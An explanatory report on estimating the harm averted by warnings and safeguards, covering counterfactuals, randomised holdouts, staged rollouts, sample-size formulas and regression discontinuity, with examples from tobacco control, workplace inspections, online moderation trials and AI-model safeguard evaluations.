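# Estimating the harm averted by responses to warnings

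## What harm averted means and how to choose a method

The harm averted by a response to a warning is the harm that would have occurred without the response, minus the harm that did occur. Health officials have to estimate it after a vaccination campaign, and legislators when a safety law comes up for renewal. A response is any action that people take because of a warning, such as a law, a treaty, a voluntary change of habit, or a safeguard. A safeguard is a measure built into or around a product, such as a filter or an access limit for an AI system. Analysts call the harm that would have occurred without the response the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so every estimate of harm averted depends on a stand-in for it.

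The difficulty is greatest when a response works best, because preventing the harm also removes the evidence that the response was needed. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), an essay on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated. The cancers did not appear partly because a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, cut ozone-depleting chemicals. *Shedding light on avoided disasters*, a paper for the United Nations disaster risk office, says that success in disaster management means that "nothing happens". Success can also go unnoticed during a catastrophe. *The 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake Sequence* points to one type of reinforced concrete building in Turkey that performed relatively well while attention went to the destruction around it.

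When a predicted harm doesn't occur, the warning may have been baseless, or people may have heeded it and prevented the harm. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the fear that AI will wipe out humanity with a century of failed prophecies. One of these, made after the gas attacks of the First World War, was that the next war would destroy European civilisation. Armies hardly used chemical weapons in that war, but governments had signed a treaty against their use in 1925. A list of failed predictions cannot distinguish baseless fears from those that people heeded. Equally, people who raise alarms can credit the response whenever a decade passes without the harm. Supporting either explanation requires an estimate of what would have happened without the response.

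### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians set the problem out with two numbers for each unit. A unit is whatever could receive the response: a person, a county, a platform, an AI model. Write Y(1) for the harm to that unit with the response and Y(0) for the harm without it. Then

harm averted = Y(0) − Y(1).

Textbooks usually subtract the outcome without the response from the outcome with it, as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) do in *Challenges in Statistics*. Reversing the order makes a prevented injury count as a positive number. A unit either receives the response or does not, so at most one of the two outcomes can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", and *Causal Inference* (2025) treats it as a missing data problem, with one of the two entries blank for every unit.

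Holland described two ways around this problem, each of which relies on an assumption that can't be tested directly. One is to assume that the unit is stable. Someone who turns on a light is sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a moment ago, but would lose that confidence if the light had been flickering all evening. A before-and-after count relies on stability, and most harms that people issue warnings about behave more like the flickering light. The other way is to estimate averages across units instead of the effect on a single unit. Units that received the response are used to estimate the average Y(1), and a comparison group of units that did not receive it is used to estimate the average Y(0). The comparison group stands in for the counterfactual, which assumes that the two sets of units are alike.

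Y(0) also needs a definition before anyone estimates it. Holland pointed out that an effect is always relative to some other cause, and "without the response" might mean doing nothing, keeping the old rule or passing a weaker one. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) include this choice in their definition of harm. An action harms someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under a stated default action. The natural default is a placebo for a drug and standard care for a negligent medical decision.

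Their leading example also shows that Y(0) − Y(1) is a net figure. Suppose a disease kills 50 of every 100 untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 20 patients in 100 die, so the harm averted is 30 deaths. But the first treatment saves 30 people and kills nobody, while the second saves 40 and kills 10 who would have recovered on their own. Because the death counts are the same, distinguishing the two requires knowing how each treatment works. Similarly, a safeguard that averts harm overall may still hurt some people. For example, a chatbot filter that blocks instructions for poisoning someone might also block advice on treating a poisoning.

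### The warning, the whole response and the single rule

People who ask what a warning achieved may mean any of three effects, each measured against a different alternative. The effect of the warning itself is measured against a world where nobody issued it, the effect of the whole response against one where nobody acted on the warning, and the effect of a single rule or safeguard against one where everything else went ahead without it.

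Estimates of the harm averted can differ widely depending on what they measure, as they do for tobacco control in the United States. The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* reports an estimate that tobacco control saved 8 million lives after the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, or 31% of the premature deaths that smoking would otherwise have caused. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* uses a simulation to estimate that there were about 436,000 fewer deaths between 1993 and 2017. These estimates do not conflict, because the first covers the whole response, while SimSmoke's counterfactual freezes policy at its 1993 level and so treats measures already in force by then as part of the world without the response. Neither number is the effect of the 1964 report itself. If the Surgeon General had not issued the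 report, some other body would probably have published the same evidence a few years later, so the report would deserve credit only for the effect of publishing earlier.

Adding up the effects of single policies overstates the effect of the whole package. In *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model*, all the policies that Brazil adopted after 1989 together cut smoking in 2010 by 45.9%, with a range of 28% to 66%. Price rises alone cut it by 27.1% and health warnings alone by 4.4%. The separate figures for price, smoke-free air, media campaigns, marketing limits, health warnings and help with quitting add up to 55.8%, well above the combined effect. Each policy in a package acts only on the smokers the others have left, so a sum of separate estimates counts some people twice.

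A warning can also change behaviour long before any law takes effect. Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Between 1980 and 1982 three American studies linked it to aspirin, and newspapers began covering the link in 1982. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require a warning label until June 1986. By then cases had already fallen by 86%, from 658 in 1980 to 93 in 1985, according to FDA figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Reye’s Syndrome Cases Decline Sharply*. Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*, compared yearly incidence with press and medical coverage and found that the steady fall began with the burst of coverage in 1982. They think the label probably helped to keep the new habit in place. An analyst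 who credited the label with the whole fall between 1980 and 1987 would be wrong, because nearly all of it happened before the label was required.

Better data from the early months of Covid-19 support the same conclusion. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone records to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and stay-at-home orders explain only 7 of them. Visits fell on both sides of county and state borders, even when only one side had an order, and they began to fall before most orders took effect. News of the virus reached both sides of every border, so a comparison between them leaves out the effect of the news and measures only the effect of the order. The study measured behaviour and doesn't estimate infections averted.

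### A worked example

Suppose a town passes a safety law after a warning, and yearly incidents there fall from 100 to 60. In a similar town that passed no law, incidents fall from 100 to 80 over the same period. Comparing the first town before and after the law gives 40 incidents averted per year. The second town's decline suggests that 20 of those would have been avoided without the law. The estimate of Y(0) is then 100 − 20 = 80, and Y(1) is 60, so the law averted an estimated 20 incidents per year.

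This step assumes parallel trends, meaning that both towns would have changed by the same amount without the law. The estimate of 20 also includes only the law's effect. If people in both towns took more care after hearing the warning, the warning may have averted up to 20 further incidents in each town, but we can't detect that from these four numbers.

The estimate is wrong if the towns differ in a confounder, which is a factor that affects both whether a town passes the law and how many incidents it has. Perhaps the town that passed the law is richer and hired more inspectors in the same year, and the inspectors alone prevented 10 incidents. Y(0) would then be 70, and the law averted 10. In the Covid-19 data the confounder was the epidemic, which frightened shoppers and led officials to issue orders. In a simple regression, the orders were associated with roughly a halving of visits. When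 Goolsbee and Syverson compared counties within the same commuting zone in the same week, the estimate was about a tenth as large.

If an estimate only compares earlier years with later ones, anything else that changed over those years can also bias it. For Reye's syndrome, BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, lists over-diagnosis in the early years, better metabolic testing and less influenza as possible reasons for the decline in cases, alongside the fall in aspirin use. The influenza explanation looks weak for at least one year, since the FDA noted that flu was severe in 1984 and the expected rise in Reye's cases did not follow, but changes in diagnosis are harder to rule out.

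Spillover is an effect of the response on units that are meant to be untreated. The simple formula assumes there is none. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) lists "no interference" among the conditions for the two outcomes to be well defined. Suppose that manufacturers redesign their product for both towns because of the law in one, and that the second town would otherwise have had 90 incidents. Then Y(0) in the first town is 90, and the law averted 30 incidents there and 10 in the second town, so the estimate of 20 is too low. If incidents instead move from the first town to the second, the estimate is too high. Goolsbee and Syverson checked for such movement by testing whether customers travelled further once an order began, and found no increase.

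Anticipation, a change in behaviour before the response formally begins, distorts the starting figure. If firms in the first town had begun to comply a year early, its "before" count of 100 might otherwise have been 110. The true Y(0) would then be 90, and the law would have averted 30. A rush to beat the deadline has the opposite effect, because it inflates the starting count. Goolsbee and Syverson found no such rush in the week before orders took effect. Anticipation was clear in the aspirin case, where Soumerai and colleagues reported that 68% of the children's aspirin on shop shelves already carried the new label in early November 1985, seven months before the rule took effect.

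A placebo test catches several of these faults at once. It repeats the analysis where no effect should exist, to see how often one appears anyway. For the two towns, an analyst could run the same subtraction on ten earlier pairs of years. If four of them produce a gap of 20 or more, a gap of 20 is weak evidence that the response had an effect. The test can also use people whom the response did not concern. An FDA research group, whose work Soumerai and colleagues cite, found that doctors' prescriptions of aspirin to children fell significantly from 1980 to 1985, with no significant fall for adults. If adult prescriptions had fallen as steeply, a general move away from aspirin would have been the more likely explanation. Passing the test does not prove the estimate right, because the test would miss a confounder that affected only children.

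### What to fix in writing before looking at the data

An analyst who has already seen the figures can often find a start date or comparison that gives the answer they want. Writing down the main choices beforehand guards against this. Holland's framework already requires most of them, because it defines an effect only for a stated unit, alternative and time of exposure, with an outcome measured afterwards.

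The unit of analysis should match the level at which people acted. Many American counties closed businesses before their states did. When Goolsbee and Syverson accounted for county orders and local deaths, they detected no separate effect from the state orders. The outcome needs a definition and a named source. For 1980, the FDA figure for Reye's syndrome is 658 cases, while the figure from the CDC, the US public health agency, is 555. The analyst should also consider whether the warning could have changed how cases were counted. Publicity about Reye's syndrome may have led doctors to report more cases, which would have hidden part of the real decline.

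The start date can be the day of the warning, the day the law passed or the day it took effect, and the aspirin case shows how much the estimate depends on this choice. The comparison includes both the default that defines Y(0) and the units used to approximate it.

The time span matters most for slow or rare harms. In the University of Michigan account, tobacco control avoided 11% of premature smoking deaths in its first decade and 48% between 2004 and 2012. Storms are less regular. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Hazard Mitigation Assistance Loss Avoidance Study Summaries* include 23 houses in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, that the agency paid $2.3 million to raise after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The first study of these houses followed Hurricane Isaac in 2012, which a tally ending in 2011 would have missed. For harms this irregular, *Shedding light on avoided disasters* recommends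 judging a measure over the range of events that could have happened, and applies the idea to the strengthening of schools in Nepal and a cyclone evacuation in India. An analyst who counts expected harm in this way should say so at the outset, because the answer can differ greatly from a count based on one storm.

### From the data to a method

Once these choices are written down, the available data determine which methods are possible. Random assignment is the strongest basis because chance alone determines who receives the response, so no confounder can influence the assignment. Cinelli and colleagues call it the gold standard and note that large technology companies run hundreds of thousands of randomized experiments a year. Without random assignment, the analyst must rely on assumptions that no data can fully test and that only knowledge of the field can make believable. According to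 Cinelli and colleagues, too much confidence in such assumptions is one way causal studies have failed.

The table lists the methods from most to least control over the comparison. An analyst would normally start at the top and use the first method for which the data exist and the assumption is believable. A method with a sound assumption is better than one higher in the table whose assumption is doubtful.

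| Data available | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides who receives the response, or when | Randomised holdout or staged rollout | The response to one group does not change the harm in the other |
| A rule applies only past a numerical cut-off, with many cases close to it | Comparison of cases just above and just below the threshold | Nobody can choose their side precisely, and nothing else changes at the cut-off |
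| Several places acted at different times, with counts before and after | Difference-in-differences | Parallel trends |
| One place acted, with long records for it and for many places that did not | Synthetic control | A weighted mix of the other places that matched the treated place beforehand would have gone on matching it |
| A long record for the treated place and no comparison group | Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same moment |
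| Very few harmful events, but good records of near misses | Analysis of accident precursors | Near misses turn into harm at a rate that is known and stable |
| No usable comparison, but a good understanding of how the harm arises | Simulation | The model is right about what people would have done without the response |
| Little data of any kind, but people who know the field well | Structured expert judgement | Experts can picture the counterfactual without leaning on the outcome they already know |

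## Randomised holdouts and staged rollouts

Workplace inspections show why it helps to choose at random who receives a response. Suppose 200 of 1,000 workplaces are dangerous, with 10 injuries a year each, and the other 800 have 2 each. Inspectors visit the dangerous ones and cut their injuries by 10%. The inspected workplaces now average 9 injuries and the others 2, so a simple comparison makes a useful programme look harmful. If the agency instead chose workplaces at random, both groups would average about 3.6 injuries without inspections, and a 10% cut would bring the inspected group down to 3.24. The difference of 0.36 injuries a year would be the harm averted per inspected workplace.

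Apart from chance differences, a lottery balances every confounder between the groups, including those nobody has thought of, so the comparison group's average outcome estimates the treated group's average Y(0). Matching and regression adjust only for confounders in the data, and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that inspection studies relying on these methods can be highly inaccurate. Chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow, and a significance test shows how large a gap chance could plausibly produce.

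### Inspections by lottery

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

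The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the study's comparison group was not randomly chosen. According to a US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study, the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew firms. They instead picked uninspected firms in the same industry and region, some of which the agency may have drawn but never visited. The department therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence as moderate.

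The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose among especially hazardous workplaces. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces from 2001 to 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, being chosen led, over four years, to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The p-value was 0.07, just short of the usual standard for significance.

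That 3% is the effect of being chosen, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the effect on those they reached was about 3 / 0.80, or 4%, which is 0.8 injuries per inspection. They also inspected 24% of the comparison group within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. Dividing by the gap in inspection rates instead gives 3 / (0.80 − 0.24), or about 5%, but this rough correction ignores the later timing of those visits.

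In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger effect for the same programme, with 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. The later visits to the comparison group and the longer period may explain part of the difference. The smaller estimate follows the plan the researchers fixed in advance, so it is the better test of whether inspections work at all. An inspection cost OSHA $3,400 on average, so the smaller estimate implies that the agency spent about $4,300 for each serious injury averted, and the larger implies about $1,400.

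### Holding out individual users

In a user-level holdout, an online platform withholds a new measure from a randomly chosen group of users and gives it to everyone else. This is usually the best design when the measure acts on one person at a time and one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, because it yields the most information from a given number of users.

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a prompt that asked Twitter users to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. Twitter enrolled users when they first wrote a reply that its software classed as offensive, then randomly assigned them to see the prompts or never see them. The trial enrolled 219,052 people over six weeks in early 2021. People in the treated group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies did not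 change significantly, so the prompt did not simply drive people away.

The holdout also shows why a count of successful interventions is a poor measure of harm averted. Treated users edited or cancelled 31% of the replies that triggered a prompt, or about 0.6 replies per user. Counting each of these as an offensive reply prevented would have overstated the effect by half, because treated users sent on average only 0.4 fewer offensive replies than control users. Some edited replies were presumably still offensive. An AI company that reports how many requests its filter blocked faces the same problem, since some users will rephrase a blocked request and try again.

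The trial used the same software to trigger the prompts and to measure the outcome, so a user who learned to write offensive replies that the software missed would count as a success. Users also became more likely to post their original reply with each prompt they saw, so the six-week result may overstate the effect over a year.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, ran a preregistered trial on seven subreddits (discussion communities on Reddit). They invited users whose toxic comments moderators had removed to talk with an AI chatbot about their behaviour. The 893 who agreed, in two waves between August 2023 and April 2024, were randomly assigned to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. Because assignment came after consent, both groups consisted of people willing to talk. Comparing chatbot users with people who ignored the invitation would have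 mixed the chatbot's effect with any differences between willing and unwilling users.

In the second wave, which used a less confrontational approach, 34% of conversations showed some self-reflection, and several users promised to do better. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, the researchers found no significant difference from the control group in toxicity, further removals or suspensions. Without the control group, they might have taken the transcripts as evidence of success. A change as small as Twitter's 6.4% would be very hard to detect among 893 people, so the trial does not show that the effect was zero. It also provides little evidence about the 80% or more of invited users who never took part.

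### When users affect one another

Spillover between users biases a user-level holdout. In the Twitter trial, people who replied to prompted users also became less offensive. Some of those people may have been in the control group, in which case the prompts improved both groups and the measured gap understated the prompts' effect.

Displacement causes the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose two groups, each of a million chatbot users, would each cause 100 incidents without a filter, and a filter stops 50 in the treated group. Twenty of the people it stops then borrow accounts from people in the control group and cause one incident each. The treated group now has 50 incidents and the control group 120, so comparing the groups suggests that the filter averted 70. But the total fell only from 200 to 170, so the filter averted 30.

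Cluster randomisation reduces spillover by randomly assigning whole regions, schools or companies, so that most people who influence one another receive the same treatment. It is the better design for a measure that changes what everyone in a community sees, or one that users can evade with a friend's help. Some spillover between clusters will remain, partly because people online often have contacts far away.

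Randomising by cluster also makes estimates less precise. People in the same region resemble one another, so a thousand users from one region provide less information than a thousand from all over the country. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users in each cluster and ρ measures how alike users in the same cluster are. With 100,000 users per region, even a ρ of 0.00001 doubles the required sample. Adding regions helps much more than adding users to each region, and a trial that assigns four countries has only four units to randomise, however many people live in them.

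### Staged rollouts in random order

In a staged rollout, every group eventually gets the measure, in random order. Suppose a company has 12 regions and switches on a safeguard in 3 of them each month. It can compare 3 treated regions with 9 untreated ones in the first month, 6 with 6 in the second, and 9 with 3 in the third. The analyst should compare regions within the same month. Treated months come later on average than untreated ones, so pooling all the months would mix the safeguard's effect with anything else that changed over the period.

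A staged rollout suits a measure that everyone will eventually receive, especially if the company or agency can't deliver it everywhere at once. But people who know when they will receive it may change their behaviour early. The comparison also ends once the last group joins, so a harm that takes a year to develop will not show up in a three-month rollout.

The order of a rollout has to be random for this to work. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the gap to estimate the tool's effects, but had to assume that petitions in the four countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Change.org had also run a split test for 26 weeks before the full launch,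 but the researchers left those weeks out because they did not know which users had the tool. Outsiders can rarely use a company's experiment unless the company tells them who was in which group.

### How many users a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how rare the harm is. Let p₀ be the share of users harmed without the safeguard and p₁ the share harmed with it. The number of users needed in each group is approximately

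n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless safeguard would appear to have an effect in only one trial in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator contains the difference the trial is designed to detect.

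If a harm strikes 1 in 100,000 users a month and a safeguard halves that rate, p₀ is 0.00001 and p₁ is 0.000005. The first term is 7.84, the bracketed part is almost exactly 0.000015, and the squared difference is 0.000000000025. The trial therefore needs about 4.7 million users in each group. In a month, about 47 users in the control group and 24 in the treated group would suffer the harm.

Detecting that a safeguard halves a rare harm requires about 47 expected incidents in the control group, however rare the harm is, so a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many users. Detecting a smaller effect requires even more users.

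| Users harmed per month without the safeguard | Users per group if it halves the harm | Users per group if it cuts the harm by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 150 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 470 million | 15 billion |

The last figure is larger than the world's population. For a catastrophe that has never happened, no sample is large enough.

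Running a trial for a year reduces the number of users needed per group from 4.7 million to about 390,000, provided that the safeguard keeps working and few people leave. Analysts can also enrol only people at high risk, as Twitter did by waiting until a user wrote something offensive, although the result then applies only to such people. They can instead count a more common event that tends to precede the harm, if there is evidence that the two rise and fall together.

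A smaller holdout helps less than one might expect. If a platform withholds the safeguard from only 5% of its users, the holdout still needs about 3.2 million people, so the platform must have at least 64 million users.

### Trials of access to AI models

Researchers have run several randomised trials with AI models, but most randomise access to a model. These trials measure how much more harm people could do with the model than without it, which is the hazard a safeguard is meant to remove.

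In one of the latest trials, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer network to look for weaknesses. They sorted participants into 20 pairs with similar experience and chose at random which member of each pair could use an AI model. Pairing reduces the role of luck in a trial this small. After eight hours, the group with AI had an average score of 65.95 for the weaknesses they found, compared with 26.75 for the group without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses in the internal network, as did 3 of the 20 without it.

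The trial reveals little about safeguards, as Yu and colleagues chose their model partly to avoid frequent safety interruptions during authorised testing. However, they also counted actions against computers outside the permitted targets, a measure that would suit a safeguard trial. Fifteen people with AI took at least one such action, compared with two people without it. A future trial could give everyone the model and randomise who also gets a safeguard designed to keep it to the permitted targets.

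The largest public trial in a biology laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), also left out the safeguards. It assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. The novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks that model the steps of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet-only group's has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success.

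That result is already out of date. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and four new frontier models launched during it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the 2025 models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Results on computer-based tasks were very different, even with earlier models. In Zhang (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone.

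No trial measures how much skill in a laboratory translates into harm in the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would go with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. That figure is an opinion, although the forecasters had better information to base it on because of the trial.

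Standards for these trials are still forming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines under five principles. It lists threats to validity that include control participants secretly using AI, spillover within teams, and model updates during the trial. It advises researchers to keep the model version fixed and to randomise whole groups when their members influence one another. For new causal claims, it sets a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

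Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They keep the 5% significance level but ask for 95% power, and they consider most existing studies too small. For the harm of 1 in 100,000, either standard raises the required sample from 4.7 million to about 8 million per group, and the two together raise it to about 12 million. Their priority makes more sense for trials meant to detect a hazard than for trials a company uses to claim credit for a safeguard. In the second case, a false positive is the more dangerous mistake, because people may then rely on protection that does not exist.

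Measuring a safeguard's effect requires comparing people who use the protected model with people who use an unprotected one. Suppose 6% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the internet alone, 20% with an unprotected model and 8% with a protected one. The model adds 14 percentage points and the safeguard removes 12 of them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, which measures what the model adds but not what the safeguard removes. Even a trial that included both versions of the model would measure the safeguard's effect on laboratory volunteers, who may try less hard to get around it than a determined criminal.

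A holdout in a deployed assistant would better estimate the harm averted in use. A search found no published example, although companies may run such tests privately. The closest study, *Safety Nudges* (2026), followed 45 chatbot users who received warnings about AI risks during their conversations. It measured their awareness and behaviour, and its sample was far too small to detect a rare harm.

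### Releases that resemble experiments

AI companies often release a model to selected partners first. This differs from a randomised rollout because the company picks the partners, and it is likely to pick organisations that it trusts. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and went to a more limited group. If the Mythos 5 users were more trustworthy, they might misuse it less despite the missing safeguards, and comparing misuse of the two would make the safeguards look useless.

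The withdrawal of both models in June 2026 was not a randomised experiment either. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the company disabled the models for all customers. Global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An analyst might want to compare cyberattacks during those 19 days with attacks before and after.

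Every customer lost access to Fable 5 at the same time, so there is no comparison group for estimating how many attacks would have occurred without the withdrawal. The timing was not random, since the government acted because of a possible way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. If news of that weakness also put defenders on alert, attacks might have fallen even if the model had stayed available. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so the withdrawal did not end their access to capable AI.

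The return of the models did not allow a clean comparison either. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the government had authorised some redeployment of Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reported that Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks to Opus 4.8, so the product after the withdrawal differed from the one before. Anthropic could have created a valid comparison by restoring access for a random half of accounts on 1 July and for the rest a week later, but this would have measured the effect of access to the model, not the effect of its safeguards.

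### Withholding protection

The main ethical objection to a holdout is that it leaves people unprotected in order to measure how many are harmed. In the example of 4.7 million users per group, the safeguard would have prevented harm to about 24 people in the control group each month. The 5% holdout reduces this number to about 16. The victims may also be people who never joined the trial. Twitter's control group sent other people about 44,000 more offensive replies than the treated group did.

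Defenders of trials reply that nobody knows beforehand whether a measure will work. The Reddit chatbots seemed promising but had no detectable effect, and a safeguard can do harm by blocking useful advice. A staged rollout also only delays protection. If a company can protect only a few regions each month, some people have to wait, and a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing who waits.

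The reply is much weaker when the company could protect everyone immediately. The delay is then only for the sake of the trial, and a staged rollout reduces the harm from that delay but doesn't eliminate it. For an annoyance such as rude replies, a few weeks' delay may be justified to find out whether the measure works. If the harm is death or serious injury and there is already good reason to think the safeguard prevents it, the company should switch it on for everyone. If the company doesn't know which of two versions of the safeguard is better, it can still randomise between them and agree in advance to stop the trial if one proves clearly worse.

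## Comparing cases just above and just below a regulatory threshold

When a rule applies only above a numerical cut-off, analysts can estimate its effect by comparing cases just above and just below the cut-off. This method, called regression discontinuity, can stand in for random assignment without taking protection away from anyone. For example, Americans can legally buy alcohol from their 21st birthday. People a month short of 21 are very similar to people a month past it, except that only the older group can legally buy alcohol. If deaths jump at that age, legal access to alcohol is the likely cause.

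*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) found that the number of days people drink rises by 21% at age 21, and the death rate by 9%. Deaths in motor vehicle accidents rise by 14%, suicides by 15%, and overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths by 30%. If people just under 21 could buy alcohol legally, about 109 would die for every 100 who die now, so the law averts about 8% of the deaths that would otherwise occur at that age. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2017) found that injuries also jump at 21, with 8.4 more hospital admissions and 71.3 more emergency visits per 10,000 person-years.

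These estimates describe people close to 21, and legal access might affect 18-year-olds differently. Part of the jump may come from the novelty of legal drinking, and a lower age limit would only move that part to an earlier birthday. The effect can also change over time. The mortality study covered 1997 to 2004, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. DeSimone found that the jump in suicides has shrunk substantially since the financial crisis (*Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*).

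The method also assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured drivers, mentions leaving education and starting full-time work as other possible reasons for drinking to change around age 21. These changes happen at many different ages, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden jump on one birthday.

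### Measuring the jump

Let S be the number that determines whether the rule applies, such as age, and let c be the cut-off. Then

harm averted at c = average harm just outside the rule − average harm just inside it,

with both averages taken as close to c as possible. Analysts usually estimate this with a regression:

Y = α + γD + f(S − c) + ε.

Y is the harm, and D is 1 for cases the rule covers and 0 for the rest. f describes how harm normally changes with S, α is the level of harm just outside the rule, and ε is the remaining variation. γ is the jump in harm at the threshold, so the harm averted is −γ.

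Leaving out f can hide an effect completely. Suppose a safety law covers factories with 50 or more workers, and each extra worker normally adds 0.1 injuries a year. Factories with 45 workers and factories with 55 both average 5 injuries a year, so comparing those averages shows no effect. Extending the trend to 50 workers from each side gives 5.5 injuries a year without the law and 4.5 with it, so the law averts about one injury a year at a factory of that size.

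### Press releases about safety violations

In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Johnson (2017), in a draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, used this rule to estimate how publicity about one workplace affects others. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so Johnson looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres of the first workplace.

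Workplaces near one with a penalty just above the cut-off had 0.45 fewer violations than workplaces near one with a penalty just below it. This difference understates the effect of a press release, because regional offices often ignored the rule for issuing them, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of one by only 26 percentage points. Analysts call this design fuzzy, as opposed to a sharp design, in which every case above the cut-off receives the response and no case below it does.

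The correction for a fuzzy design is the one used earlier for OSHA's inspection lottery:

effect of the response = jump in the outcome / jump in the share of cases that received the response.

Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations. Workplaces in the comparison group averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release cut violations at nearby workplaces by about 73%. The result applies to cases in which the cut-off decided whether OSHA issued a release. It assumes that crossing the cut-off affects nearby workplaces only through the release.

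The same division turns the effect of reaching the drinking age into an effect of drinking. Dividing the 9% rise in deaths by the 21% rise in drinking days gives 0.43, which matches the estimate by Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) that 10% more drinking days lead to 4.3% more deaths. If legal access also moves drinking from homes to bars, and more people then drive home drunk, this figure overstates the effect of the extra drinking days.

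The analyst must also choose a bandwidth, the distance from the cut-off within which cases are included. A narrow bandwidth keeps the cases similar but leaves few of them, so the estimate is noisy. A wider one includes more cases, but an error in f can then look like a jump. One common compromise gives more weight to cases near the cut-off and picks the bandwidth with the smallest expected error. Johnson found the drop of 0.45 violations with this approach. Weighting all penalties within $10,000 of the cut-off equally gave a drop of 0.63. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is still worth asking for the result at several bandwidths.

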